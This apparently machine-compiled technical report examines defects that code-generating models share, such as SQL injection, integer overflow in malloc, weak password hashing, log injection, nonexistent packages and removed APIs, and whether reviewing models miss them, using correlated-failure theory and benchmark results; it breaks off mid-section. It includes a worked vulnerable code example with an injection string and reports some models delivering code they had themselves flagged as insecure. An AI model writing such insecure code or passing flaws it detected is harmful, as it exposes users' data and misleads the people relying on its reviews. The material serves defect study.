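# Defects that code-generating models share and tend to miss in review

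## What code models write, what they review, and the four kinds of defect

Code-generating models are large language models that write programs from a description in ordinary language or by continuing existing code. Developers also use them to check code before it goes into a product. On GitHub, the largest host of source code, a proposed change is called a pull request, and others can comment on it before it joins the main program. Automated agents started over 40% of GitHub's pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* (2026).

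Often the same model writes code and reviews it. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI agents to review the code those agents wrote. People still did most of the reviewing in spring 2026. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* summarises a Harvard study of over 700 software companies, which found that 80% had AI review tools in March 2026, but agents left only 23.3% of the review comments.

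In this report, the writer is the model that produced the code under review, and the reviewer is the model that looks for defects in it. In same-model review, one model fills both roles; in cross-model review, the reviewer is a different model. Either way, writer and reviewer have probably learned from much of the same public code, which raises a worry about four kinds of defect: insecure patterns, names of software packages that do not exist, calls to outdated library functions, and logic errors that look right. Whether many models make the same mistake is a separate question from whether a model reviewing the code misses it.

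### How a model learns to write code

Training starts with prediction. The model receives a long stretch of text, cut into small units called tokens, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Over the whole body of text, this amounts to minimising

L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

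where xₜ is the token at position t. Nothing in the sum depends on whether the code is correct or safe. A habit counts for more if more programmers have it.

Most leading developers keep their training text secret, so we can only infer how far two commercial models overlap. Open projects give a fair idea of what the text contains. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a collection that covers 619 programming languages and includes bug reports, pull requests with their review comments, notebooks and documentation as well as code. Its basic filters drop machine-generated files, encoded data and files with very long lines, and a further step removes malicious code, but an ordinary file with a security hole would pass. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) pairs the same GitHub code with questions and answers from the Stack Exchange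 forums.

Models therefore tend to write the patterns they saw most often in training, and the way tools sample from a model can make those patterns even more frequent. Suppose that 70% of public examples of some task do it the unsafe way and 30% the safe way (the numbers are invented). A model that has learned these frequencies gives the two options probabilities of about 0.7 and 0.3. Many tools sample at a low "temperature" T, which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 0.2, the model writes the unsafe version nearly 99% of the time. In real prompts, the surrounding code and the wording of the request also affect the odds, but a model can still end up almost always writing what most programmers write.

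Library choices show this effect. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models, mostly from the 2024 generation, 525 Python tasks and asked them to use an external library without naming one. All eight used the same three libraries most often. They used NumPy, a numerical library, in 192 of the 305 tasks whose reference solution did not use it. The models' recommendations, requested separately, only weakly predicted what they then used, so a model can recommend a better option and still write code with the common one.

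Newer models do not all share the same defaults. In *ProgramBench* (2026), where models could use any language to rebuild existing programs, GPT 5.4 wrote 79% of its solutions in Python, while Sonnet 4.6 divided its solutions among Rust, Go, Python and C or C++.

Public repositories contain a lot of insecure code, and *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) describes working but unsafe code as the "path of least resistance" for a model trained on them.

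Later training changes some of this. The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), on an open coding model from the Chinese company Alibaba, describes the usual stages. After prediction training, the model is fine-tuned on selected example answers and then trained by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a program, a machine runs it against unit tests (short checks that a given input gives the expected output), and training makes the choices behind passing programs more likely. The Qwen team also included tasks that check for security. But the usual objective rewards code that runs and meets the literal request, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out, and most requests don't mention security.

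In the Qwen recipe, models wrote many of the unit tests, and the team kept the tests on which most independently generated solutions agreed. This filters out random mistakes, but a mistake that most of the solutions share could end up in the tests as the correct answer. The team also used an older Qwen model to rewrite web pages and produce worked examples for the new one. This is one way that models in the same family, meaning models from one developer that share much of their data and methods, can come to resemble each other.

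The training data also has a knowledge cutoff, a date after which it contains little or nothing. For Qwen3-Coder-Next that date is 30 September 2025, so by December 2026 the model lacks information about fourteen months of changes to the libraries it calls, unless someone supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool.

### What a reviewer reads and what it returns

A review's basic input is the diff, the list of lines that a change adds and removes. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) defines the task as a function that takes a diff, plus optional context such as nearby files, and returns a set of findings. Each finding gives the file, line range, type of problem, severity and a description of what is wrong. The input may or may not include the original request.

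*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's reviewer for its Codex coding agent. The reviewer uses the same underlying model as the agent. GPT-5 caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms when it could read the whole repository and run code than when it had only the diff. Anthropic's *Code Review* documents a similar product. Several agents read the diff and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step tests their candidate findings against the code's actual behaviour and discards those that fail. The remaining findings appear as comments on the relevant lines. The comments neither approve nor block the change, and the repository's owners can list kinds of finding that the reviewer should not report.

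Recall and precision measure how well a reviewer does. Recall is the share of real defects that it reports, and precision is the share of its reports that are real defects. The other reports are false alarms. (Many papers combine precision and recall in a single score, F1, their harmonic mean.) On a public benchmark of 50 real pull requests in which people had marked 136 problems, Kumar and colleagues found that Claude Haiku 4.5 reported 56 of the problems, a recall of 41%, along with 116 false alarms. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only 30, a recall of 22%, with 55 false alarms. These counts depend on the list of marked problems, because a genuine defect that people overlooked counts as a false alarm when a reviewer reports it.

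Sonnet's lower recall need not mean that it is worse at seeing defects. It posted half as many comments. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026) reports low recall for Qwen3-Max and Kimi-K2 for much the same reason, namely that they make cautious predictions. At OpenAI the caution is deliberate. Trębacz and colleagues want a comment only where its expected value is high:

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of human checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

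They accepted somewhat lower recall in return, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. When a review omits a defect, the reviewer may therefore have noticed it and left it out, or may never have examined the relevant case. Livshits (2026), in *LLMs + Security = Trouble*, describes the second possibility in automated security checks, where "not found" often means only that the check never reached the relevant case.

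*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often judge that correct code fails its requirements. Training on unit tests can make this worse. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) asked models to fix 1,512 correct programs. The small model Qwen3.5-4B left 30.6% of them unchanged before training with a unit-test reward, and 19.3% after. Every program in that training had a bug, so the model was never rewarded for leaving code unchanged. A reward that also penalized needless edits raised the figure to 48.0%, the same as for OpenAI's far stronger GPT-5.6 Sol.

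### Packages, APIs and CWE numbers

Programmers usually rely on packages, bundles of ready-made code that they install from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can register an unclaimed package name on these registries. When a model refers to a package that does not exist, the error is called a package hallucination.

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions that a package offers to other programs. Maintainers usually deprecate a function before removing it in a later version. A deprecated function still works but carries a warning.

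CWE numbers come from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of types of security flaw. CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which an outsider's input becomes part of a database command, and CWE-327 is weak cryptography. *A Systematic Evaluation of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods* (2025) lists both among the flaws in generated code.

### One change with all four defects

Suppose an online shop asks a model to "let customers download their orders from the last 30 days, counting today, with a total at the bottom." The `day` column holds dates as text, such as 2026-12-05. The model proposes the following change.

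```python
import pandas as pd
from datetime import date, timedelta
from <PACKAGE-THAT-DOES-NOT-EXIST> import save_report     # missing package

def export_recent_orders(db, customer, path, days=30):
    query = f"SELECT day, amount FROM orders WHERE customer = '{customer}'"  # insecure pattern
    orders = pd.read_sql(query, db)
    start = date.today() - timedelta(days=days)
    recent = orders[orders["day"] >= str(start)]          # logic error
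    total = pd.DataFrame([{"day": "total", "amount": recent["amount"].sum()}])
    table = recent.append(total)                          # outdated API
    save_report(table, path)
```

**The missing package.** In a real case, a plausible package name would replace the placeholder, and nothing in the diff would show that the package doesn't exist. To catch this, a reviewer needs to know what is on PyPI today. That takes a second to look up, but a model can recall it only roughly from its training data.

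The **insecure pattern** is in the query, which pastes the customer's name into a database command. If someone enters `' OR '1'='1` as a name, the condition is true for every row and the download contains everybody's orders. The reviewer needs to know that the value should be passed separately, as a parameter, and that `customer` comes from outside the program, which may only be clear from another file.

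One kind of defect is a call to an **outdated API**. For example, the maintainers of pandas, a library for tabular data, deprecated `DataFrame.append` in 2022 and removed it in version 2.0 in April 2023. Its replacement is `pd.concat`. A reviewer needs to know which version of pandas the project installs and what that version removed. This is a mild case because current models' training data covers the change, but it would not cover a removal made last month.

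The **logic error** is in the date range, where counting back 30 days and including both ends gives 31 days. The download looks fine and the total adds up. To catch the error, a reviewer needs the words "counting today" from the request and has to count the days. A reviewer that sees only the diff can't check the line against the request.

Running the code exposes some of these defects. The import fails immediately if nobody has registered the package name, and `append` fails under any recent version of pandas. The other two lines work on ordinary data. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) notes that security flaws often occur in programs that do what the user asked, so functional tests alone tend to miss them.

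### Two questions, four combinations

The two questions from the start give four combinations. The entries are illustrations and carry no measured rates.

| | A reviewer sees it | A reviewer misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Many models make it** | Customer input pasted into a database query, when the reviewer has instructions to look for security flaws | A call to a function that the maintainers removed after the knowledge cutoff of writer and reviewer alike |
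| **Few models make it** | One model's misspelt variable name | One model's 31 days in place of 30, when the reviewer never receives the request |

Whether code models share a defect does not tell you whether they miss it in review. A model writes code by producing a likely continuation, but in review it has the finished line in front of it and an instruction to look for faults. The most widespread mistakes can be the easiest to catch. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026) sorted 86,726 errors made by seven older models, including GPT-4.1-mini, and found that all seven produced undeclared variables and missing imports, which a compiler reports without any reviewer.

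Insecure code is the more informative case because compilers don't flag it. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) found that models can identify vulnerabilities in code that they or other models wrote, and that some delivered code they had labeled insecure in a comment. In *Broken by Default* (2026), five older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, flagged 70 of 89 flaws in their own output. A reviewer that flagged everything would catch all 89, so the count is hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a model cannot detect the kinds of defect it tends to write.

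The fact that models miss a defect in review also doesn't show that they often write it. In the main test by Kumar and colleagues, none of five models found any defects in 19 of 150 code samples, but those defects came from a script that planted them or from real projects' bug fixes.

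## How to tell a shared blind spot from a bug that is hard for everyone

A defect gets past review when one model introduces it and the reviewing model misses it. This happens more often if the two models tend to go wrong on the same tasks. They may do so because they learned the same mistakes or because some tasks are hard for anyone, and these explanations are easy to confuse.

### The escape rate

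For a given task, let g be the chance that the writer introduces a defect, and let m be the chance that the reviewer misses it if it is there. (Assume for simplicity that a task has at most one defect.) The chance that a defect escapes is then g × m, and the escape rate is the average of this over all tasks:

mean(g × m) = mean(g) × mean(m) + cov(g, m).

The last term is the covariance of g and m. It is positive if the reviewer tends to do worse on the tasks where the writer does worse, negative if the reviewer tends to do better on them, and zero if there is neither tendency.

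Suppose that half of the tasks are hard and half are easy, with these invented numbers:

| | g | m | Escapes in 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 0.18 | 0.5 | 45 |
| Easy tasks | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |

The mean of g is 0.10 and the mean of m is 0.30, so if the two were unrelated we would expect 30 escapes per 1,000 tasks. The true figure is 46, and the covariance of g and m accounts for the extra 16. On hard tasks, g is 0.08 above its mean and m is 0.2 above its mean, and on easy tasks they are below by the same amounts. The covariance is therefore 0.08 × 0.2 = 0.016, or 16 escapes per 1,000 tasks.

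A benchmark score can also overstate the share of real defects a reviewer catches. This reviewer would have a recall of 70% on a benchmark with equal numbers of planted defects in hard and easy tasks. But 90 of the writer's 100 real defects are in hard tasks, so the reviewer catches only 54 of the 100.

The models in the example could fail on the same hard tasks without having anything in common, since a human reviewer who had never seen the writer's training data would fail on them too. The example therefore shows correlated failure, meaning that two programs or reviewers fail on the same cases more often than they would by chance, but not necessarily a shared blind spot. A shared blind spot is a class of defect that a reviewer misses more often when a similarly trained model wrote the code than when the code came from elsewhere.

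Detecting a shared blind spot requires a control, which is the same class of defect, on the same tasks, in code written by people or by unrelated models. Suppose that on the hard tasks the reviewer misses 50% of the defects in people's code but 70% of those in a similarly trained model's code. When that model writes the code, the rate of defects that escape review rises to 64 per 1,000 tasks. If the reviewer missed only 50% of the model's defects, the rate would be 46, so the blind spot adds 18.

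Even this comparison can mislead if one source's defects are subtler than the other's. A strong model makes few easy mistakes, so the defects in its code may be hard for any reviewer to find. To check for this, two models can each review their own code and the other's. Suppose model A misses 50% of the defects in its own code and 30% of those in model B's. If B misses 45% of A's defects and 25% of its own, A's defects are probably just harder to see. If B instead misses 30% of A's defects and 50% of its own, each model does worse on its own code, which a difference in difficulty can't explain. But this check can't reveal a blind spot that A and B share, so it doesn't replace the comparison with human code.

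The comparison also depends on letting models and people each make their own mistakes, because a reviewer that reads only the code will treat two identical files alike, whoever wrote them. A shared blind spot can arise within a single class of defect because each class is broad. For example, a model trained similarly to the reviewer might mostly make off-by-one errors that look right to the reviewer, while people make a wider mix.

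### Why independently written programs fail together

Software engineers faced this problem decades before language models. In N-version programming, several teams separately write the same program from one specification, and the system runs every version and uses the majority output. Proponents expected very high reliability because they assumed that programs written by separate teams would fail independently.

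In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 outputs for each input with those of a reference program.

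The programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. If pᵢ is the failure rate of program i, then under independence the chance that at least two programs fail on an input is

1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ = Π(1 − pᵢ) and P₁ = P₀ × Σ pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ).

If the programs failed independently, the chance that two or more would fail on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the chance that none fails and P₁ is the chance that exactly one does. For these programs, that comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once.

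About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found occurred in two or more programs, but a shared mistake didn't always lead to a shared failure. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. This caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but only eight inputs made more than one of them fail. Another mistake was to forget that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at the middle one is 180 degrees, not only when the angle is zero. It caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Two programs can also fail on the same input for different reasons, so *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) recommends inspecting the programs by hand to see whether they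 share a root cause.

Knight and Leveson offered several explanations for the shared faults but could not choose between them. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and in a questionnaire the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts those were. The faults may also reflect common human misconceptions. Or compilers and tests may remove the unusual mistakes first, leaving a larger share of common ones.

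The result was controversial enough that Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Voting can still help. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) point out in *Modelling software design diversity* that three of the programs voting together were on average about ten times as reliable as one program, although some trios did worse than some single programs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with modern coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* and found that the agents' programs also fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

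The theory came at about the same time. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagined a whole population of programmers who could have written the program. Let θ(x) be the share of them whose program would fail on input x. If you pick two programmers at random and they work separately, both programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, this gives

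P(both fail) = mean(θ²) = mean(θ)² + var(θ).

The variance in difficulty across inputs is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise it is positive, and the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the programmers had no contact. If one program fails on an input, that input was probably a hard one, so the other is more likely to fail on it too.

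The effect can be very large when programs are reliable. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example in which one input makes up 99% of use and every program handles it correctly. A randomly chosen program fails 0.58% of the time, so if failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.0034% of the time. Instead they fail together 0.37% of the time, about 110 times as often, because all the failures occur in the remaining 1% of use.

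Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to programmers who use different methods, A and B, and so find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = mean(θ_A) × mean(θ_B) + cov(θ_A, θ_B).

This has the same form as the escape rate, with the writer's chance of a defect in place of θ_A and the reviewer's chance of a miss in place of θ_B. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If the reviewer in the earlier example missed 10% of defects on the writer's hard tasks and 50% on its easy ones, only 14 defects per 1,000 tasks would escape. Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real project, but they think that, other things being equal, two different methods are usually better than using the same one twice. However, a weaker reviewer from another model family could let through more defects than the writer's own model would, even if its mistakes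 are less related to the writer's.

An input's difficulty, θ, is defined for a particular population. If everyone in that population learned the same wrong idea, θ is high on the inputs where that idea matters, so a high θ can mean either a shared misconception or an input that is hard for everyone. The only way to tell them apart is to look at people or models that learned from different sources.

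### Measuring how far two sets of failures overlap

Suppose that two programs attempt T tasks, that one fails on F₁ of them and the other on F₂. If their failures are independent, the expected overlap is

F₁ × F₂ / T.

Suppose one program fails on 40 of 200 tasks and another fails on 30. If their failures were independent, we would expect both to fail on 40 × 30 / 200 = 6 tasks. If both actually fail on 18, the overlap is three times what we would expect.

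The Jaccard overlap is the number of tasks on which both fail, divided by the number on which at least one fails. Here it is 18 / (40 + 30 − 18) = 18/52, or about 0.35. It runs from 0 (no failures in common) to 1 (exactly the same failures), but its chance level is not zero. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, independence gives about

p₁p₂ / (p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂),

which is 0.09 for rates of 20% and 15%. The chance level rises as programs get worse. Two independent programs that each fail half of the tasks have a Jaccard overlap of about 0.33.

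A pair of programs from Knight and Leveson's data shows why it helps to report both measures. Over a million inputs, one program from Virginia failed on 323 and one from California failed on 936. If their failures were independent, the expected overlap would be 0.3 inputs, but the Californian program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginian one did. The Jaccard overlap is still only 323/936, or 0.35, because it can't exceed the smaller number of failures divided by the larger.

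Neither measure removes the effect of difficulty. If 50 of the 200 tasks are hard, one program might fail on 35 of the hard tasks and 5 of the easy ones, and the other on 25 and 5. If they fail independently within each group, we would expect 35 × 25 / 50 = 17.5 shared failures on the hard tasks and 5 × 5 / 150, or about 0.2, on the easy ones. The total is almost 18, the number observed, so difficulty alone would explain the overlap that looked three times too large.

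### Do language models share their errors?

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random picks among the three wrong answers would match 33% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, models picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

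More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers, even after adjusting for whether they shared a developer. On Helm, an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy went with about 5.5 percentage points more agreement, while a shared developer went with only 2 points more. On Hugging Face, the same increase in accuracy went with only 1.4 points more agreement, compared with nearly 7 for a shared developer and nearly 8 for a shared base architecture.

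Kim and colleagues also used models as judges, marking other models' answers against the judge's own. Each judge gave credit for every wrong answer it shared, so it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer. A reviewer that passes a defect because it would have written the same line makes a similar mistake. The comparison is imperfect, though, because reviewing a line is a different task from writing it.

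Random choice is too low a baseline for judging the 60% agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If models that err on a question choose among its three wrong answers with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, two independent models will agree 0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 54% of the time. Forecasts have a similar problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. But any sensible forecasters will err in the same direction when something unlikely happens, so some correlation is expected even without a shared flaw.

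Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the two leaderboards with this in mind. (Garg also worked on the 2025 paper.) They used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance that model j gets item i right is

Φ(aᵢθⱼ + dᵢ).

Here θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is how easy the item is, aᵢ is how sharply the item separates able models from weak ones, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Each answer option counts as an item, so a tempting wrong option is a hard item. Allowing difficulty to vary across items substantially reduced the remaining correlation between models and made it slightly negative for some pairs.

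In a second experiment, Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, and the models' errors appeared unrelated. The correlation returned as they added models from other developers. When all the models are similar, a question they all get wrong for a shared reason looks like a hard question. Jo and colleagues could not tell whether shared errors or question difficulty explained the Helm results. On Hugging Face, models clustered by developer and model family more than by subject matter, and the researchers concluded that some of the shared error there is real. They recommend trying several reasonable baselines on a varied set of models and explaining any disagreement between the results.

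The format of a test can also produce shared errors. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) studied 24 models and found that the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. That pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. A wrong answer key can also make models that are both right seem to share an error. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions as one possible reason for the confident wrong answers that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared. Code benchmarks can have the same problem when a test or label is wrong.

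Newer models still share errors under a stricter baseline. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. For each pair, they estimated the pull of tempting wrong answers from how often the other models chose the same one. On a scale where 0 is the overlap in errors expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the average pair scored above 0. The score was 0.17 among the pairs whose ordinary writing was most alike, by a compression-based measure, and 0.09 among the least alike. Some of this overlap could still be due to difficulty, because the baseline uses each model's overall error rate rather than separate rates for hard and easy questions.

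Picking models from different companies may not make their errors less alike. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judge which of two answers is better. On one benchmark, the errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, compared with 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. The correlation was only 0.07 when a leading model was paired with an open-weight one. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which covers 15 models that estimated rough quantities, errors were not measurably more alike within a model family than across families. Neither study tested code review, so the effect of switching developers still needs to be measured there.

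Agreement on a wrong answer is also weak evidence of what caused the error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. The paper attributes the errors to shared misconceptions, which is plausible, but the models might instead have lacked the same facts or failed to apply a rule they could have stated.

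### Four causes of a miss

When a reviewer's comments omit a real defect, the remedy depends on the cause. There are four main possible causes, and each requires a different test.

The reviewer may lack a fact it needs, such as a change made to a library after its training. The test for such a **knowledge gap** is to supply the fact, for example by adding the library's release notes to the prompt, and repeat the review. Models with similar knowledge cutoffs can all have the same gap and miss the same bug. That alone is not a shared blind spot, because the reviewer would miss the same outdated call in a person's code.

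The most direct cause of a shared blind spot is a **shared misconception**, where writer and reviewer hold the same wrong belief, so the defect looks correct to both. If one of the four programmers who compared cosines in Knight and Leveson's study had reviewed another's program, the reviewer would probably have missed the mistake. You can test for this by asking the reviewer about the point directly, without showing it the code. A model with the misconception will give the wrong answer. Adding more reviewers with the same belief won't help, but running the program on a borderline case might.

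Sometimes a model has **unapplied knowledge**, meaning that it knows a rule when asked but doesn't use it while writing or reviewing code. For example, it might correctly explain why customer input should never go straight into a database command, then approve a query that does just that. A tester can check for this by asking about the rule in one conversation and having the model review the code in another. If the model knows the rule but misses the defect, the tester can tell it which class of defect to look for and see whether it then finds it.

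An **unreported finding** is a defect that the reviewer detects but leaves out of its review, perhaps because it was told to report only serious problems. Asking the reviewer for every suspicion, however minor, may reveal the defect. It may also appear in the review tool's list of candidate findings, if the tool keeps one.

The last two causes can be hard to tell apart, because a prompt that names the class of defect may make the reviewer either look for something it had overlooked or report something it had already seen. If there is a record of the reviewer's candidate findings, it helps to distinguish them. Naming the class also gives away part of the answer and may just make the reviewer flag more code, so the test also needs correct programs to count false alarms.

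## Insecure patterns copied from common code

Insecure code usually works. The safe version often needs an extra line to handle a case that ordinary users never trigger. Many programmers leave that line out, so a model trained to predict their code tends to leave it out too.

### Three unsafe defaults

A C program that needs memory for n whole numbers typically asks for it like this:

```c
int *buf = malloc(n * sizeof(int));
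```

`malloc` reserves a block of memory of the size in brackets, and `sizeof(int)` is the size of one whole number, usually 4 bytes. On a 32-bit system the size is a 32-bit value, which starts again from zero when it reaches 2³². If n is 2³⁰ + 1, then

4 × (2³⁰ + 1) = 2³² + 4, which becomes 4.

The program reserves 4 bytes, enough for one number, and then tries to write over a billion numbers there. An outsider who can choose n can therefore overwrite memory that the program uses for other things. One extra line before the call prevents this (`SIZE_MAX` is the largest possible size):

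```c
if (n > SIZE_MAX / sizeof(int)) return NULL;
```

On a 64-bit system, the same request comes to 4,294,967,300 bytes, the correct amount, and `malloc` either allocates all of it or returns `NULL`. If n is a 32-bit number, the multiplication can't overflow on such a system, but the result can still be cut short if the program stores it in a 32-bit variable first. The missing check is therefore a real flaw on 32-bit devices but often harmless on a modern server.

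Password storage has a similar shortcut. Websites keep a hash of each password, a scrambled value that should not reveal the password. The quick way to compute one in Python is `hashlib.sha256(password.encode()).hexdigest()`. But SHA-256 is fast, and the same password always gives the same hash, so an attacker can hash millions of likely passwords in advance and look up the stolen values. In *Broken by Default*, such a lookup recovered a password of six lowercase letters in 0.01 milliseconds. Password-hashing functions such as bcrypt are deliberately slow and add a different random value, called a salt, for each user.

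The third example is log injection. A program might log incoming messages by writing `f"[{timestamp}] Received: {msg}"` to a file. If a message contains a line break, the text after the break appears as a separate entry, so an attacker can forge log entries. Removing line breaks from `msg` fixes this. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models from seven families, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 119 short tasks. In every family, nearly all the working code for log tasks had this flaw. The results were almost the same for code that copies text into the headers of a web response, although more than half of GPT-5's working programs were safe.

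### Why models choose the unsafe version

*Broken by Default* attributes the missing `malloc` check to training data, on the grounds that C code on the internet overwhelmingly omits it. This is plausible, but the paper gives no count of such code.

Models seem to favor whatever code the language or prompt makes easiest, safe or not, as well as whatever is most common. De Moura and colleagues compared the same type of flaw across programming languages. One task involved YAML, a text format for settings, which some loaders read unsafely, letting a malicious file run code. In Python, where the prompt imported an unsafe loader, 80% of the working programs were insecure, compared with none in JavaScript, where the loader is safe by default. For signed login tokens, 73% of working Go programs were insecure, but only 4% of Python ones were, because the Python library does not read a token until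 the programmer names the permitted signing method.

Models sometimes reproduce vulnerable code from memory. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) took 150 vulnerabilities in real projects, removed the affected code and asked six models without network access to write it again from a description that never mentioned security. Security experts who read 120 failed attempts found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability, and that Claude Fable 5 did so word for word more than any other model.

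Some unsafe coding patterns are new. In a text-search task, earlier models searched for the user's exact words, but the newest flagship models from Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek treated those words as a search pattern. This lets an attacker submit a pattern that ties up the computer. De Moura and colleagues don't know whether training favours more general solutions like this one.

### How often models write insecure code

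In the best-known early measurement, *Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2022), Pearce and colleagues tested GitHub Copilot, then a new coding assistant, on tasks covering 18 types of flaw. About 40% of its suggestions were vulnerable. *Guiding AI to Fix Its Own Flaws* (Yan, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) lists this result alongside other rates from the period, the highest being 76% for GPT-3.5.

Recent rates depend heavily on the test. *SPLASH* (Rahman, Akil and colleagues, 2026) used 899 tasks, mostly from two existing benchmarks. *SecReason* (Han, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used 173 tasks from the benchmarks CWEval and SecCodeBench. Like Wu and colleagues, both teams ran each program against functional tests and separate security tests.

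| Test | Models | Working programs that fail a security test |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 6% and 8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Open-weight models | 24–60% |
| Han and colleagues, CWEval | Six open-weight models, including Kimi K3 | 13–36% |
| Han and colleagues, SecCodeBench | The same six | 43–61% |
| Wu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol and three other models | 72–76% |

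The last row follows from the pass rates. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 89.1% of the tasks, but code that was also secure for only 24.7%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, reached 25.1%.

GPT-5.6 Sol therefore appears in the table with both 8% and 72%. Wu and colleagues chose vulnerabilities that programmers had actually introduced, favoured those with large fixes, and tested each program only for that flaw. Their figure measures how often a model repeats a known human mistake, and the rate in everyday code could be much lower. The amount of code does not explain the gap, because the models produced working and secure code at least as often when they had to write a whole repository as when they wrote a single function. Wu and colleagues suggest that the code around a missing function leads the model to restore the old, vulnerable version.

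Evidence on whether newer models write more secure code is mixed. *Specification Before Generation* (2026) cites a report by the security company Veracode, which covered over 100 models. Their code failed 44% of security tests, a rate that had hardly changed in four years. De Moura and colleagues compared successive models within each family and found that every family now writes more code that both works and is secure. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of programs from OpenAI's models that worked but were insecure fell from about 30% to 13%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was still at 28%. Some of the improvement may be because newer models saw the public test tasks during training.

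Closed models also do better on short tasks than on realistic ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) found that the strongest closed models of October 2026 wrote code that was both working and secure 73–75% of the time on CWEval, but 56–59% on BaxBench, where they build the server side of a web application.

### What *Broken by Default* measured

*Broken by Default* (April 2026) reports some of the highest rates of insecure code for models in ordinary use. It gave seven models 500 prompts each, 100 in each of five security-sensitive areas. An analyser called COBALT searched the 3,500 resulting programs for risky patterns and, where it could, passed them to Z3, a solver that looks for numbers that satisfy a formula. For `malloc`, the formula is satisfied by any 32-bit n that makes the requested size smaller than n. The value 2³⁰ + 1 does, so the solver returns it as a "witness" and the analyser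 counts the flaw as proven.

COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs. Among the models, the rate ran from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. It differed much more by subject:

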